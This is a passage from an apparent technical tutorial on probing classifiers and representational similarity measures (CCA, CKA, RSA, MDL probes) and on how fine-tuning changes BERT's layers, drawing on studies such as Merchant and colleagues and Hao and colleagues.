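The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it learned the arbitrary ones almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity considerably. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

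Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network. Its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer, 31.4 on the second and 20.6 on the untrained network. The second layer therefore beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the tags there.

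A control task needs an ordinary train/test split, in which test words can also appear in training. If all test words are new, a probe cannot have learned their random tags, so control accuracy falls to chance and selectivity no longer measures memorisation.

A control task always gives a word the same label, even a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model, reports selectivity results that contradicted its other experiments. The prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which made it the least selective method tested.

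Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging. Random word labels rule out only one shortcut, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

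### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how difficult it is for a probe to learn the tags as well as how accurately it finally predicts them. Their measure can be explained with two people who both have the layer-6 vectors. Only one has the tags, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A tag with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a tag with probability 0.9 takes only about 0.15.

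In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the tags in blocks. The first block goes without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per tag for $K$ possible tags. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second, retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. If the blocks end at words $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr),$$

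where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ words, $x$ stands for the vectors and $y$ for the tags.

For example, suppose 8,000 training words are split into blocks that end at words 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. With 17 tags, encoding the first block takes $1{,}000 \times 4.087$, or 4,087 bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probes then average 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 bits per tag on the later blocks. Those blocks take 900, 1,000 and 1,200 bits, bringing the total to 7,187. Without any probe, all 8,000 tags would take about 32,700 bits, so the probes compress them by a factor of 4.5. If the probes for a different layer average 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3 bits per tag, the last probe is just as good, but the total is 9,287 bits because the probes needed more examples to learn the pattern.

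Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with code length on ELMo. On the context-free word vectors, a large MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the real tags always had the shorter code. Code length was also more stable across seeds, whereas accuracy was higher for the first layer than the second with one seed and lower with another.

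A variant of the code directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and also prunes unneeded units. On ELMo's first layer, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length and selectivity can rank layers differently. In Voita and Titov's tests, the real tags had a shorter code on ELMo's first layer (96 kilobits) than on its second (115), but Hewitt and Liang found the second layer more selective. Code length is shorter when tags are easy to predict from the vectors, even if the probe relies on word identity, whereas easily readable word identity lowers selectivity. Code length is therefore more useful for judging how easily part of speech can be extracted from layer 6, and the control task is more useful for judging whether the layer holds more than a record of its words.

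### Do probe results carry over to new text?

Even a probe that passes these checks may be relying on a peculiarity of its corpus. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ratings, the probes averaged 0.587 on new texts from their training corpora and 0.379 on texts from other corpora. Their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper suggests that the probes had picked up on the language and topic of the texts. Testing only on held-out texts from the same corpora would not have revealed this, so the researcher should also test her part-of-speech probe on a different kind of text, such as film reviews if she trained it on news.

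A probe's weights can also be less trustworthy than its accuracy. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares how well classifiers decode a concept with how reliably the direction representing it can be estimated. In one model, accuracy fell from 98.3% for English text to 62.5% for Yoruba, while reliability fell from 0.85 to 0.10, with an interval that included zero. Before interpreting a probe's weights, it helps to train the probe on two separate halves of the data and check that the weights agree.

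*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly questions whether structural probes find abstract syntax or rely on simpler cues, and tests the influence of word distance, tree depth and word predictability. Word distance is an obvious candidate because linking neighbouring words already gets almost half the links right.

### Which layer holds the property?

The simplest way to locate a property is to train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores. Tenney, Das and Pavlick objected that information may be spread over several layers, and that BERT may discard it higher up. They instead gave one probe a weighted sum of all the layers,

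$$h_i = \gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where layer 0 is the embeddings, $\gamma$ is an overall scale, and the positive weights $s_\ell$ add up to one. The probe learns the weights along with its other parameters. Their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell s_\ell$, summarises which layers it relied on most.

These weights are easy to overinterpret. If layers 6 and 7 contain nearly the same information, the probe can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. The weights also depend on how large each layer's vectors are. As *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) notes, the weights are learned only from the training data, so they do not show which layers matter on new text.

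Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore added a measure based on held-out scores. They trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. They averaged the layer numbers, weighted by those gains, to get the expected layer. If layers 1, 2 and 3 added 6, 1 and 1 points and later layers added none, the expected layer would be $(6+2+3)/8$, or about 1.4. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines an expected-layer measure with structural probes.

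The two measures can differ considerably. For many tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large, the biggest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Both measures gave broadly the same order of tasks, with syntax before meaning. Comparison with CCA requires single-layer scores, because CCA works on one layer at a time and a score from a mix of layers cannot be assigned to any one of them.

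### Clusters instead of classifiers

Zhou and Srikumar objected that every probe score depends on the choice of classifier, since one representation may work better with a linear probe and another with an MLP. Their method, DirectProbe, examines how the labelled vectors are arranged. Each vector starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest convex shape that contains all its points) would overlap a cluster with a different label. It stops when no more merges are possible.

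If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly. The 17 part-of-speech tags formed exactly 17 clusters in BERT-base, but 1,487 in RoBERTa-large. Across BERT-base's layers, the smallest distance between differently labelled clusters rose and then fell, as did the accuracy of the best classifier. In the last layer, 99% of part-of-speech errors involved pairs of tags from the closest third of the distance range, but that third contained 102 of the 136 pairs, so most errors would be expected to fall there anyway.

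DirectProbe still uses classifiers, since it finds each distance by fitting a linear separator between two clusters. The distances depend on scale, so doubling the length of every vector would double them without making the labels any easier to separate. With 769 or fewer examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labelling of 768-dimensional vectors, so the number of clusters is informative only for larger datasets.

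### Decodable does not mean used

None of these checks shows whether BERT uses the information that a probe can decode, which is the gap Belinkov described. In the control tasks, a linear probe recovered the random tags of 71.2% of words from ELMo's first layer because word identity was decodable there. ELMo can't have used those tags, since Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training. Part of speech might likewise be recoverable from layer 6 as a by-product of information that BERT encodes for other purposes.

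A failed probe is inconclusive too. Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out that a pattern may be present even if their classifier does not find it. To test whether BERT uses information about part of speech, the researcher has to intervene, for example by removing that information from the vectors and checking whether BERT's predictions get worse.

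## When the two methods must agree and when they can differ

The researcher now has a CCA similarity score between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of layer 6, and the accuracy of a part-of-speech probe on each version. CCA and linear probes both use weighted sums of the same 768 columns, so each result limits what the other can be. The strength of that limit depends on which directions in the layer encode part of speech.

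### A probe is close to CCA with the labels

CCA needs two matrices with matching rows, and the researcher can use the tags as the second one by encoding them as a one-hot matrix. Each tag has a column, and each word's row has a 1 in the column for its tag and 0 in the others. With 17 tags the matrix has 17 columns, but every row adds up to 1, so only 16 independent columns remain after centring, and CCA gives at most 16 canonical correlations.

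Take any weighted sum of the layer's columns, $Xw$, which assigns one number to each word. A weighted sum of the tag columns gives all nouns one value, all verbs another, and so on. The one that correlates best with $Xw$ gives each tag the average of $Xw$ over its words. The squared correlation is then the share of the variance of $Xw$ that lies between tags:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{w^\top S_B w}{w^\top S_B w + w^\top S_W w},$$

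where $S_B$ is the covariance of the tag averages and $S_W$ the covariance of the words around their tag's average. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for separating labelled groups, looks for the $w$ that maximises the ratio of the first term to the second. That ratio equals $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$, which goes up whenever $\rho^2$ does, so LDA and CCA choose the same directions. *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012), a review of such methods, lists this equivalence.

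The linear probe from the previous section differs slightly from LDA. It is trained to raise the probability of the correct tags, so words near a boundary between two tags influence it most, whereas LDA uses only the averages and the overall spread. If the word vectors for each tag were normally distributed with the same covariance, both methods would find the same boundaries given enough data. BERT's vectors don't meet these conditions, so the two will differ somewhat.

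CCA between two layers can also find the directions that separate the tags, without using any labels. According to *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018), if two sets of measurements are related only through the class of each item, the canonical directions of each set include its LDA directions, which separate the classes. Two versions of a BERT layer share far more than parts of speech, including word identity and position, so their leading canonical directions could reflect any of this shared information.

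### When every canonical correlation is 1

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have the same number of independent columns and every canonical correlation between them is 1. Then $Y = XA$ for some invertible matrix $A$. If a probe on $X$ uses the weights $w$, a probe on $Y$ can use $A^{-1}w$ and produce the same outputs, since $YA^{-1}w = Xw$. The best unregularised linear probe therefore does equally well on both layers, for part of speech or any other label. So does the best unregularised MLP, because its first layer can absorb $A^{-1}$.

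This guarantee is about the best possible probe. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the input, and $A$ can change the scale of every direction. The relation $Y = XA$ must hold on the test sentences as well as on the text used for CCA. If $Y$ has more independent columns than $X$, correlations of 1 show only that $Y$ contains everything in $X$, so a probe on $Y$ could do better.

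Real correlations fall short of 1. To see how far the probes can then diverge, take any target with one number per word, such as 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else. Let $R^2_X$ and $R^2_Y$ be the shares of its variance that least-squares regressions on the two layers explain. For layers of equal rank, a standard result about the angles between subspaces gives

$$\lvert R^2_X - R^2_Y\rvert \le \sqrt{1-\rho_{\min}^2},$$

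where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest canonical correlation. If it is 0.99, the two shares can still differ by 0.14. The average correlation, which is what similarity studies usually report, doesn't appear in the bound at all.

Theory predicts correlations of 1 only at BERT's output, based on a proof by Roeder and colleagues for models with identical output probabilities. Unregularised linear probes on the final vectors of two such models must therefore agree. But the proof requires more candidate answers than the vectors have dimensions, so BERT-base needs at least 769. Predicting hidden words from a vocabulary of 30,000 meets this condition, but classifying sentiment as positive or negative does not. With two answers, the probabilities determine only one direction of the final vectors. Two fine-tuned BERTs could agree on the sentiment of every film review and still differ in all the other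 directions, including any that encode part of speech.

### From canonical correlations to a single property

Between these extremes, the researcher can calculate how much of a property carries over from one layer to the other. Let $z$ be a target exactly linear in $X$, centred and scaled to length one. One example is the raw score that her probe on the pretrained layer gives each word for being a noun.

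The canonical directions of $X$, written $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_p$, have length one, are mutually uncorrelated and together span the columns of $X$. So the target can be written as

$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i^2 = 1.$$

The number $a_i^2$ is the share of the target that lies along direction $i$. Now she predicts $z$ from $Y$ by least squares. Each $h_i$ has a partner $g_i$ in $Y$, with which it has correlation $\rho_i$, and it is uncorrelated with all the other canonical directions of $Y$. The best prediction of $h_i$ is therefore $\rho_i g_i$, and the best prediction of the whole target is $\sum_i a_i\rho_i g_i$. The partners are also uncorrelated and of length one, so the squared length of this prediction is a simple sum:

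$$R^2_{z\mid Y} = \sum_i a_i^2\rho_i^2.$$

This is the share of the target's variance that a linear readout can recover from $Y$. In the earlier toy example of two-column layers, the canonical correlations were 1 and 0.6. A target entirely along the first direction is fully recoverable. The share is 0.36 for a target along the second direction and 0.68 for one whose variance is split equally between the two.

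The last figure is also the mean squared canonical correlation, which is the same sum with every $a_i^2$ equal to $1/p$. PWCCA is close to another special case, in which the targets are the 768 columns of $X$, so each direction counts in proportion to its variance. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the correlations and the inner products in PWCCA's weights gives the share of the total variance of $X$ that a regression on $Y$ explains. A similarity score and a probe thus use the same correlations but weight them differently.

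The researcher can compute the weights for her own probe by taking the inner product of its scores with each $h_i$. If the weighted sum for the noun score is 0.95, the fine-tuned layer can reproduce nearly everything the old probe used to score nouns. A low sum is less conclusive, because the actual tags are never exactly linear in $X$. The fine-tuned layer may represent nouns in a way that the pretrained layer didn't, and a new probe could detect this.

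### Two cases with 768 directions

Two invented pairs of layers show how far the similarity score and the probe can come apart. Each layer has 768 independent directions.

In the first pair, 20 directions have a canonical correlation of 1 and the other 748 have 0.3. The mean squared score is

$$\frac{20\cdot 1 + 748\cdot 0.09}{768} = 0.11.$$

This similarity score is lower than the 0.15 that two unrelated layers would get by chance with 5,000 tokens, so the researcher might easily conclude that fine-tuning had replaced the layer. But if the label lies within the 20 shared directions, its weighted sum is 1 and a linear probe can read it as well as before. Twenty directions are enough for part of speech, since 17 tags need at most 16.

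In the second pair, 765 directions have a correlation of 1, and the three that hold the label have a correlation of 0. The score is $765/768$, or 0.996, but the weighted sum for the label is zero because the second layer has lost everything that the probe on the first layer used. For a label with two values, such as positive and negative sentiment, a single direction can be enough to hold the label. Losing it would lower the mean squared score by only 0.0013.

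Whether CKA detects the loss in the second pair depends on how much variance the lost directions have. Suppose the 765 shared directions have equal variance in both layers, and the other three are unrelated but each have 20 times as much variance. Those three hold about 7% of the total variance, and CKA is $765/(765 + 3\cdot 20^2)$, or 0.39. If each of the three instead has a twentieth of the variance of a shared direction, CKA is above 0.9999. SVCCA could give a perfect score in that case, because its cutoff might discard the three directions before it compares the layers.

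A high enough CCA score guarantees that nothing in $X$ has been lost. The shortfalls $1-\rho_i^2$ add up to $p$ times one minus the mean squared score, and in the worst case this whole total falls on one direction. With $p = 768$, ensuring that no linear target loses more than a tenth of its variance requires a score of at least $1 - 0.1/768$, or about 0.9999. Fine-tuning will rarely leave a layer that close to the original.

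### Similarity as an average over random probes

The equal weights in the mean squared score have an interpretation in terms of probing, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, extended to other measures. For a target $z$ and a layer $X$ with $n$ words, they choose the weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac1n z^\top Xw - \frac12 w^\top G_X w.$$

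The first term rewards a readout $Xw$ that follows the target, and the second penalizes its size, measured using the matrix $G_X$. The best readout from $Y$ is found in the same way. The inner product of the two readouts is high when both layers give similar predictions for the same words. This inner product is averaged over many random targets and, for CCA and CKA, divided by the corresponding averages for each layer compared with itself.

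With $C_X$ for the covariance matrix of the columns, $I$ for the identity matrix and $\kappa$ for a positive number, different penalties lead to different measures:

| Penalty $G_X$ | Readout | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| $C_X$ | ordinary least squares | mean squared canonical correlation |
| $C_X + \kappa I$ | ridge regression | GULP distance (from the gap between readouts) |
| $I$ | weights proportional to each column's covariance with the target | linear CKA |

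The first row means that mean squared CCA is the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers. CKA is the same kind of average, but its readouts do not correct for variance. If two components correlate equally strongly with the target and one has ten times the variance of the other, it contributes ten times as much to the readout.

The random targets must have identity covariance, meaning that the values for different words are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Such a target is pure noise, so with 10,000 words, a regression on the 767 independent columns of a BERT layer would explain only about 7.7% of its variance on average. CCA measures whether two layers explain the same part of the target.

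Linguistic labels are very different from random noise. Nearly every *the* has the same tag, and the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning needed no more than 64 or 128 of BERT's 768 dimensions to recover parse trees. A label like that puts most of its weight on a small part of the layer, so its weighted sum can be far from the average. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for targets with any covariance, which could be used to average over plausible linguistic labels instead of noise, but they left a full investigation to future work. They also suggest comparing networks on a fixed set of targets chosen for the purpose, which is close to running a set of probes.

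### Regularised probes need a stricter match

Most people train probes with some regularisation, and the guarantee that a perfect CCA score gives then no longer holds. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which multiplies the readout along a principal component of variance $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a component of variance 1 keeps 91% of its contribution and one of variance 0.01 keeps 9%.

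If fine-tuning shrank one direction of layer 6 to a tenth of its length, neither the CCA correlations nor the accuracy of an unregularised probe would change. A ridge probe would nearly stop using that direction. Its accuracy would change little on a label that lay entirely along the direction, because shrinking all the scores together doesn't change their order. It would lose more accuracy on a label spread over several directions, because it would rely mainly on the large ones.

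Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) defined GULP, a distance between layers based on regularised probes. They first centre both layers and scale them to the same total variance. The distance is then the largest gap between the two layers' ridge predictions, over all targets of limited size. They proved that for any positive penalty, the distance is zero only when one layer is a rotation or reflection of the other, which is also when linear CKA is exactly 1. With no penalty, the squared distance becomes $2p(1-R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}})$ for two layers with $p$ directions each, so it carries the same information as mean squared CCA.

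Boix-Adserà and colleagues' formula for the distance does not quite match this definition. For two uncorrelated layers with one direction each, the largest gap without a penalty is 1, but the formula gives $\sqrt2$. The formula sums the squared gaps over all independent targets, so its value is an upper limit on the worst case and can be far above it when two layers differ a little in many directions. Harvey and colleagues show that the version computed from data equals an average over random targets.

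Researchers disagree about whether the adjustable penalty is useful. Kornblith and colleagues considered a closely related version of CCA and rejected it for exploratory work, partly because the penalty makes it less clear what "similar" means. Boix-Adserà and colleagues see the adjustable penalty as an advantage, since a larger penalty groups networks more coarsely. For someone who has already trained a ridge probe, the obvious choice is the probe's own penalty, adjusted for the rescaling of the layers.

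Procrustes distance limits how different the readouts can be. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance after dividing each matrix by its overall size, and $D^2$ the average squared gap between the CKA-type readouts from the two layers, with the penalty scaled to match. Harvey and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{P^4}{r} \le D^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{r},$$

where $r$, which is at least 2, is roughly the number of dimensions over which the difference between the layers is spread. A Procrustes distance of 0.1 keeps $D^2$ below 0.02, when it could be as high as 2. The reverse doesn't hold. If the difference is spread over 200 dimensions, $D^2$ can't exceed 0.02 even when the layers have nothing in common and $P$ has its maximum value of $\sqrt2$. A small Procrustes distance is therefore stronger evidence than a small average gap between readouts. But $D^2$ is still an average over random targets, so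 neither number rules out the loss of one particular label.

### Accuracy and explained variance

All these results concern explained variance, whereas probing studies usually report accuracy. Harvey and colleagues mention extending their framework to classifiers as future work. In a simple case the conversion is easy. Suppose that two tags are equally common and that the readout is normally distributed within each, with the same spread. If the tags explain a share $R^2$ of the variance of the readout, the best cutoff classifies a proportion

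$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}\right)$$

of the words correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 84%, 0.8 to 97.7% and 0.9 to 99.9%. Dropping from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore costs about two points of accuracy, and dropping from 0.5 to 0.4 costs about five. With 17 tags of very different frequencies there is no single conversion. If interjections make up 0.1% of the words, a layer could lose them completely and the overall accuracy would barely move.

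Inferring similarity from equal accuracy is even riskier, because a probe can do equally well on two layers that share little besides information about the tags, as in the first pair of 768-dimensional layers.

Even when probes and similarity measures agree, the individual neurons may be organised differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra training term that pushed neurons preferring the same digit to respond alike. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 whether or not a network had the extra term, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes-based score changed significantly. Yet a measure of how the neurons' response patterns are arranged fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and accuracy on heavily blurred digits fell from 31.8% to 28.2%. CKA and Procrustes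 distance can fail to detect such a reorganisation because they ignore rotations by design, and a rotation can completely change what each neuron responds to. The experiment used small convolutional networks, and the difference in robustness was modest.

Bertram and colleagues also found a case where classifier accuracy showed a loss that similarity measures did not. They compared small groups of neurons with the full recorded population in several animal datasets. In one set of recordings from mouse visual cortex, they chose the groups either from across the full range of response patterns or from a few tight clusters. RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum for both kinds of group, but a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours had an accuracy of 0.80 for the widely spread groups and 0.20 for the clustered ones.

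## Applying both methods to a fine-tuned BERT

Almost any combination of similarity score and probe accuracy is mathematically possible, so we need experiments to find out which ones fine-tuning produces. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used both probes and representational similarity analysis (RSA), rather than CCA, on the same fine-tuned versions of BERT-base.

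BERT was fine-tuned separately on three tasks. The first was natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, using over 433,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. The second was question answering, in which the model marks where the answer starts and ends, using over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles from SQuAD. The third was dependency parsing, in which the model links each word to the word it depends on and names the link. Parsing was included as a contrast because earlier probes had suggested that pretrained BERT already contains much of what a parser needs. The fine-tuned models reached 83.3% accuracy on MNLI, an F1 score of 89.2 on SQuAD and 96.3% correctly labelled links in parsing.

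### Small losses in the edge probes

Merchant and colleagues trained edge probes for eight linguistic properties on pretrained BERT and on each fine-tuned model. Each probe read a learned mix of all the layers, so the scores measure what a model retains as a whole.

The table gives the F1 score on pretrained BERT, followed by the change from that score, in points. "Embeddings" refers to a probe on the context-free token vectors, and "untrained" refers to a probe on a BERT with random weights.

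| Property | Pretrained | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Embeddings | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −9.0 | −13.6 |
| Phrase labels (constituents) | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 | −24.1 |
| Dependency labels | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −15.6 | −18.2 |
| Entity types | 96.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −6.6 | −10.0 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −13.6 | −15.0 |
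| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 | −6.2 |
| Proto-roles (such as acting on purpose) | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −6.6 | −12.2 |
| Relations between entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 |

Fine-tuning changes 16 of the 24 scores by less than one point and only one by more than three. The untrained network scores between 6 and 41 points below pretrained BERT. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information.

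(These are the figures of the published workshop version. In their April 2020 preprint, Merchant and colleagues gave the two baselines for phrase labels the other way round. The published order is more plausible, because the untrained network does worse than the embeddings on all seven other properties. The preprint gives the gain in phrase labelling after parsing as 4.35 points.)

Merchant and colleagues also described the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs with different seeds, which they put at ±0.7 points. This is true of many entries in the table but not of the largest, since the loss in semantic roles after SQuAD is four times that size. The loss also looks more serious when the baseline is the token embeddings rather than the untrained network. Context adds 13.6 points to what the embeddings alone provide for semantic roles, and fine-tuning on SQuAD removed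 2.9 of them, or about a fifth. Coreference lost a similar share after fine-tuning on parsing. These losses would be more fairly described as mild forgetting than as no forgetting.

The one large gain makes sense, since phrase structure and dependency structure are closely related. Dependency labeling itself gained only 0.2 points after training on parsing because it had little room to improve. The edge probe receives both words of each link and only has to name the link, and it already scored 95.5 with pretrained BERT.

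A probe might reach the same final score even if the property had become harder to extract. To check for this, Merchant and colleagues also ran the minimum description length probes of Voita and Titov, which count how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. They found minimal differences on most properties. The only significant difference was that fine-tuning on parsing made dependency labels easier to learn from few examples.

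Merchant and colleagues then applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to each layer and measured how closely the ranking of predicted distances and depths in the parse tree matched the true ranking. After fine-tuning on parsing, the predictions improved from about layer 5 upwards. After MNLI or SQuAD, they hardly changed, except for a small drop in the last layer. In the preprint, the drop was larger when they counted correct links and correct roots instead, since both depend on picking a single best answer. They suggested that the last layer loses some syntax because it has to serve only the new output, and they found a similar pattern with edge probes on the last layer alone.

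### RSA finds most of the change near the top

For the similarity analysis, Merchant and colleagues ran Wikipedia sentences through both models and sampled 5,000 tokens. They applied RSA to each layer using the cosine similarities of all pairs of tokens (about 12.5 million pairs). To avoid relying on one pretraining run, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks, and averaged the scores.

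In all three models the lowest layers stayed very close to the pretrained ones, but the point of departure varied:

- The MNLI model changed least. Its second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 (±0.02) with the pretrained layer.
- The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then fell away.
- The parsing model departed from the original as early as layers 4 and 5.

For parsing, the two methods show changes at about the same layers. RSA shows that the representation starts to change at layers 4 and 5, and the structural probe shows that syntax becomes easier to read from about layer 5. Neither result alone would support the natural interpretation that fine-tuning reorganised these layers to bring out syntax, because RSA does not measure syntax and the probe measures only syntax.

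Readers comparing layer numbers with other work may need to shift them by one. In their freezing experiment, Merchant and colleagues describe freezing through layer 8 as leaving three layers free, which is true of a 12-layer model only if the first layer is number 0. If they numbered layers the same way elsewhere, their layer 5 is the sixth layer.

Their choice of cosine similarity is a weakness, because Timkey and van Schijndel later found that a single dimension dominates it in most layers of BERT. Some of the change that RSA measured could therefore come from that one dimension. Merchant and colleagues warned that RSA can respond to signals that don't affect the model's behaviour, and partly for this reason they averaged over three pretraining runs. But averaging does not remove the problem if every BERT develops a dominant dimension. The conclusion is safer because studies with other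 measures, described below, also find most of the change near the top of the model.

### Why do the top layers change when the probes barely do?

Fine-tuning on SQuAD substantially changed the representations in the top layers, but no probe's score fell by more than three points. Both results can be true because a probe uses only the few directions that encode its label. The edge probes could also draw on any layer, so if fine-tuning removed information about semantic roles from layer 12, for example, the probe could shift its weight to layer 8.

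This leaves open whether the changes in the top layers matter for the task or are a side effect of training. Merchant and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out.

In the first experiment, the researchers froze the embeddings and the lowest layers, and fine-tuned only the layers above them. A frozen layer remains identical to the pretrained one, so its RSA score is exactly 1. MNLI accuracy did not drop significantly until the freezing reached the last two layers. SQuAD performance dropped significantly once three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance fell with the fewest layers frozen. The tasks follow the same order as in the RSA results, at roughly the same depths.

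When lower layers are frozen, the top layers still start from their pretrained weights, which may already contain useful features. In the second experiment, Merchant and colleagues therefore removed the top layers and fine-tuned the task from an earlier layer. Three layers were enough to perform comparably to the full model on MNLI, and five were enough on SQuAD. (The plot's caption makes a weaker claim, that both tasks approach full performance by layer 6.) Parsing again needed more layers. Merchant and colleagues inferred that most MNLI examples require only shallow processing.

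Together, these results explain why the probing and RSA findings are consistent. To learn MNLI or SQuAD, BERT only has to adapt its upper layers, and ordinary fine-tuning changes those layers most. The lower layers stay close to their pretrained state, so a probe that uses all layers can still recover the linguistic information from them.

The experiments do not show that the fine-tuned models use this information. Merchant and colleagues cite work in which MNLI models relied on shortcuts, such as how many words the two sentences share. They suggest that BERT can still use better features but often relies on shortcuts instead.

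Two of Merchant and colleagues' explanations are less convincing. They attribute the deeper changes in the SQuAD model to the syntactic constraints involved in choosing an answer. But this model lost more than the other two on part of speech, dependency labels and semantic roles, so its deeper changes did not make such information easier to read. The second explanation concerns parsing. Probes on frozen BERT recover syntax well, yet a parser built on frozen lower layers does much worse than one that can change them. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole tree takes several layers of processing, and leave the question to future work. Part of the gap may arise because a parser must find every link between words, which edge probes never have to do.

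### Fine-tuning changes some text more than other text

The scores above all come from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. When Merchant and colleagues instead sampled 5,000 tokens from the MNLI development set, the MNLI model differed significantly more from the pretrained one. The SQuAD model also changed more on SQuAD examples than on Wikipedia sentences. In both cases the change was still greatest in the top layers.

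The results did not differ significantly between examples from the training set and examples from the unseen development set, so memorisation of particular examples is an unlikely cause. MNLI and SQuAD inputs consist of two pieces of text, while the Wikipedia inputs were single sentences. This difference in format does not fully explain the results either, because the trends were similar when Merchant and colleagues used only the first sentence of each MNLI pair or only the question from SQuAD.

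The 0.84 for MNLI therefore describes text on which the model had changed comparatively little. The probes may have missed losses that occur mainly on the text of the fine-tuning task, because most of the edge-probing data came from OntoNotes, a general annotated corpus, and none came from MNLI or SQuAD. Merchant and colleagues also ran their two methods on different text. In the running example, a researcher who fine-tunes BERT on film reviews should compute the similarity score and the probe accuracy on the same words, once with film reviews and once with ordinary text.

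### SVCCA and attention in BERT-large

In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT-large on MNLI, RTE (a smaller inference dataset), SST-2 (sentiment) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences are paraphrases). They then used SVCCA, a member of the CCA family, to compare each layer of the pretrained model with the same layer of the fine-tuned one. They defined the SVCCA distance between the two as one minus the mean canonical correlation.

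They also measured how fine-tuning changed the attention patterns. For each word, an attention head assigns weights to all the words in the input, and these weights add up to one. Hao and colleagues compared the weights before and after fine-tuning using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and averaged it over all words and all 16 heads in each layer. Attention changed drastically in the last layers and little elsewhere, while the SVCCA distance rose more gradually with depth.

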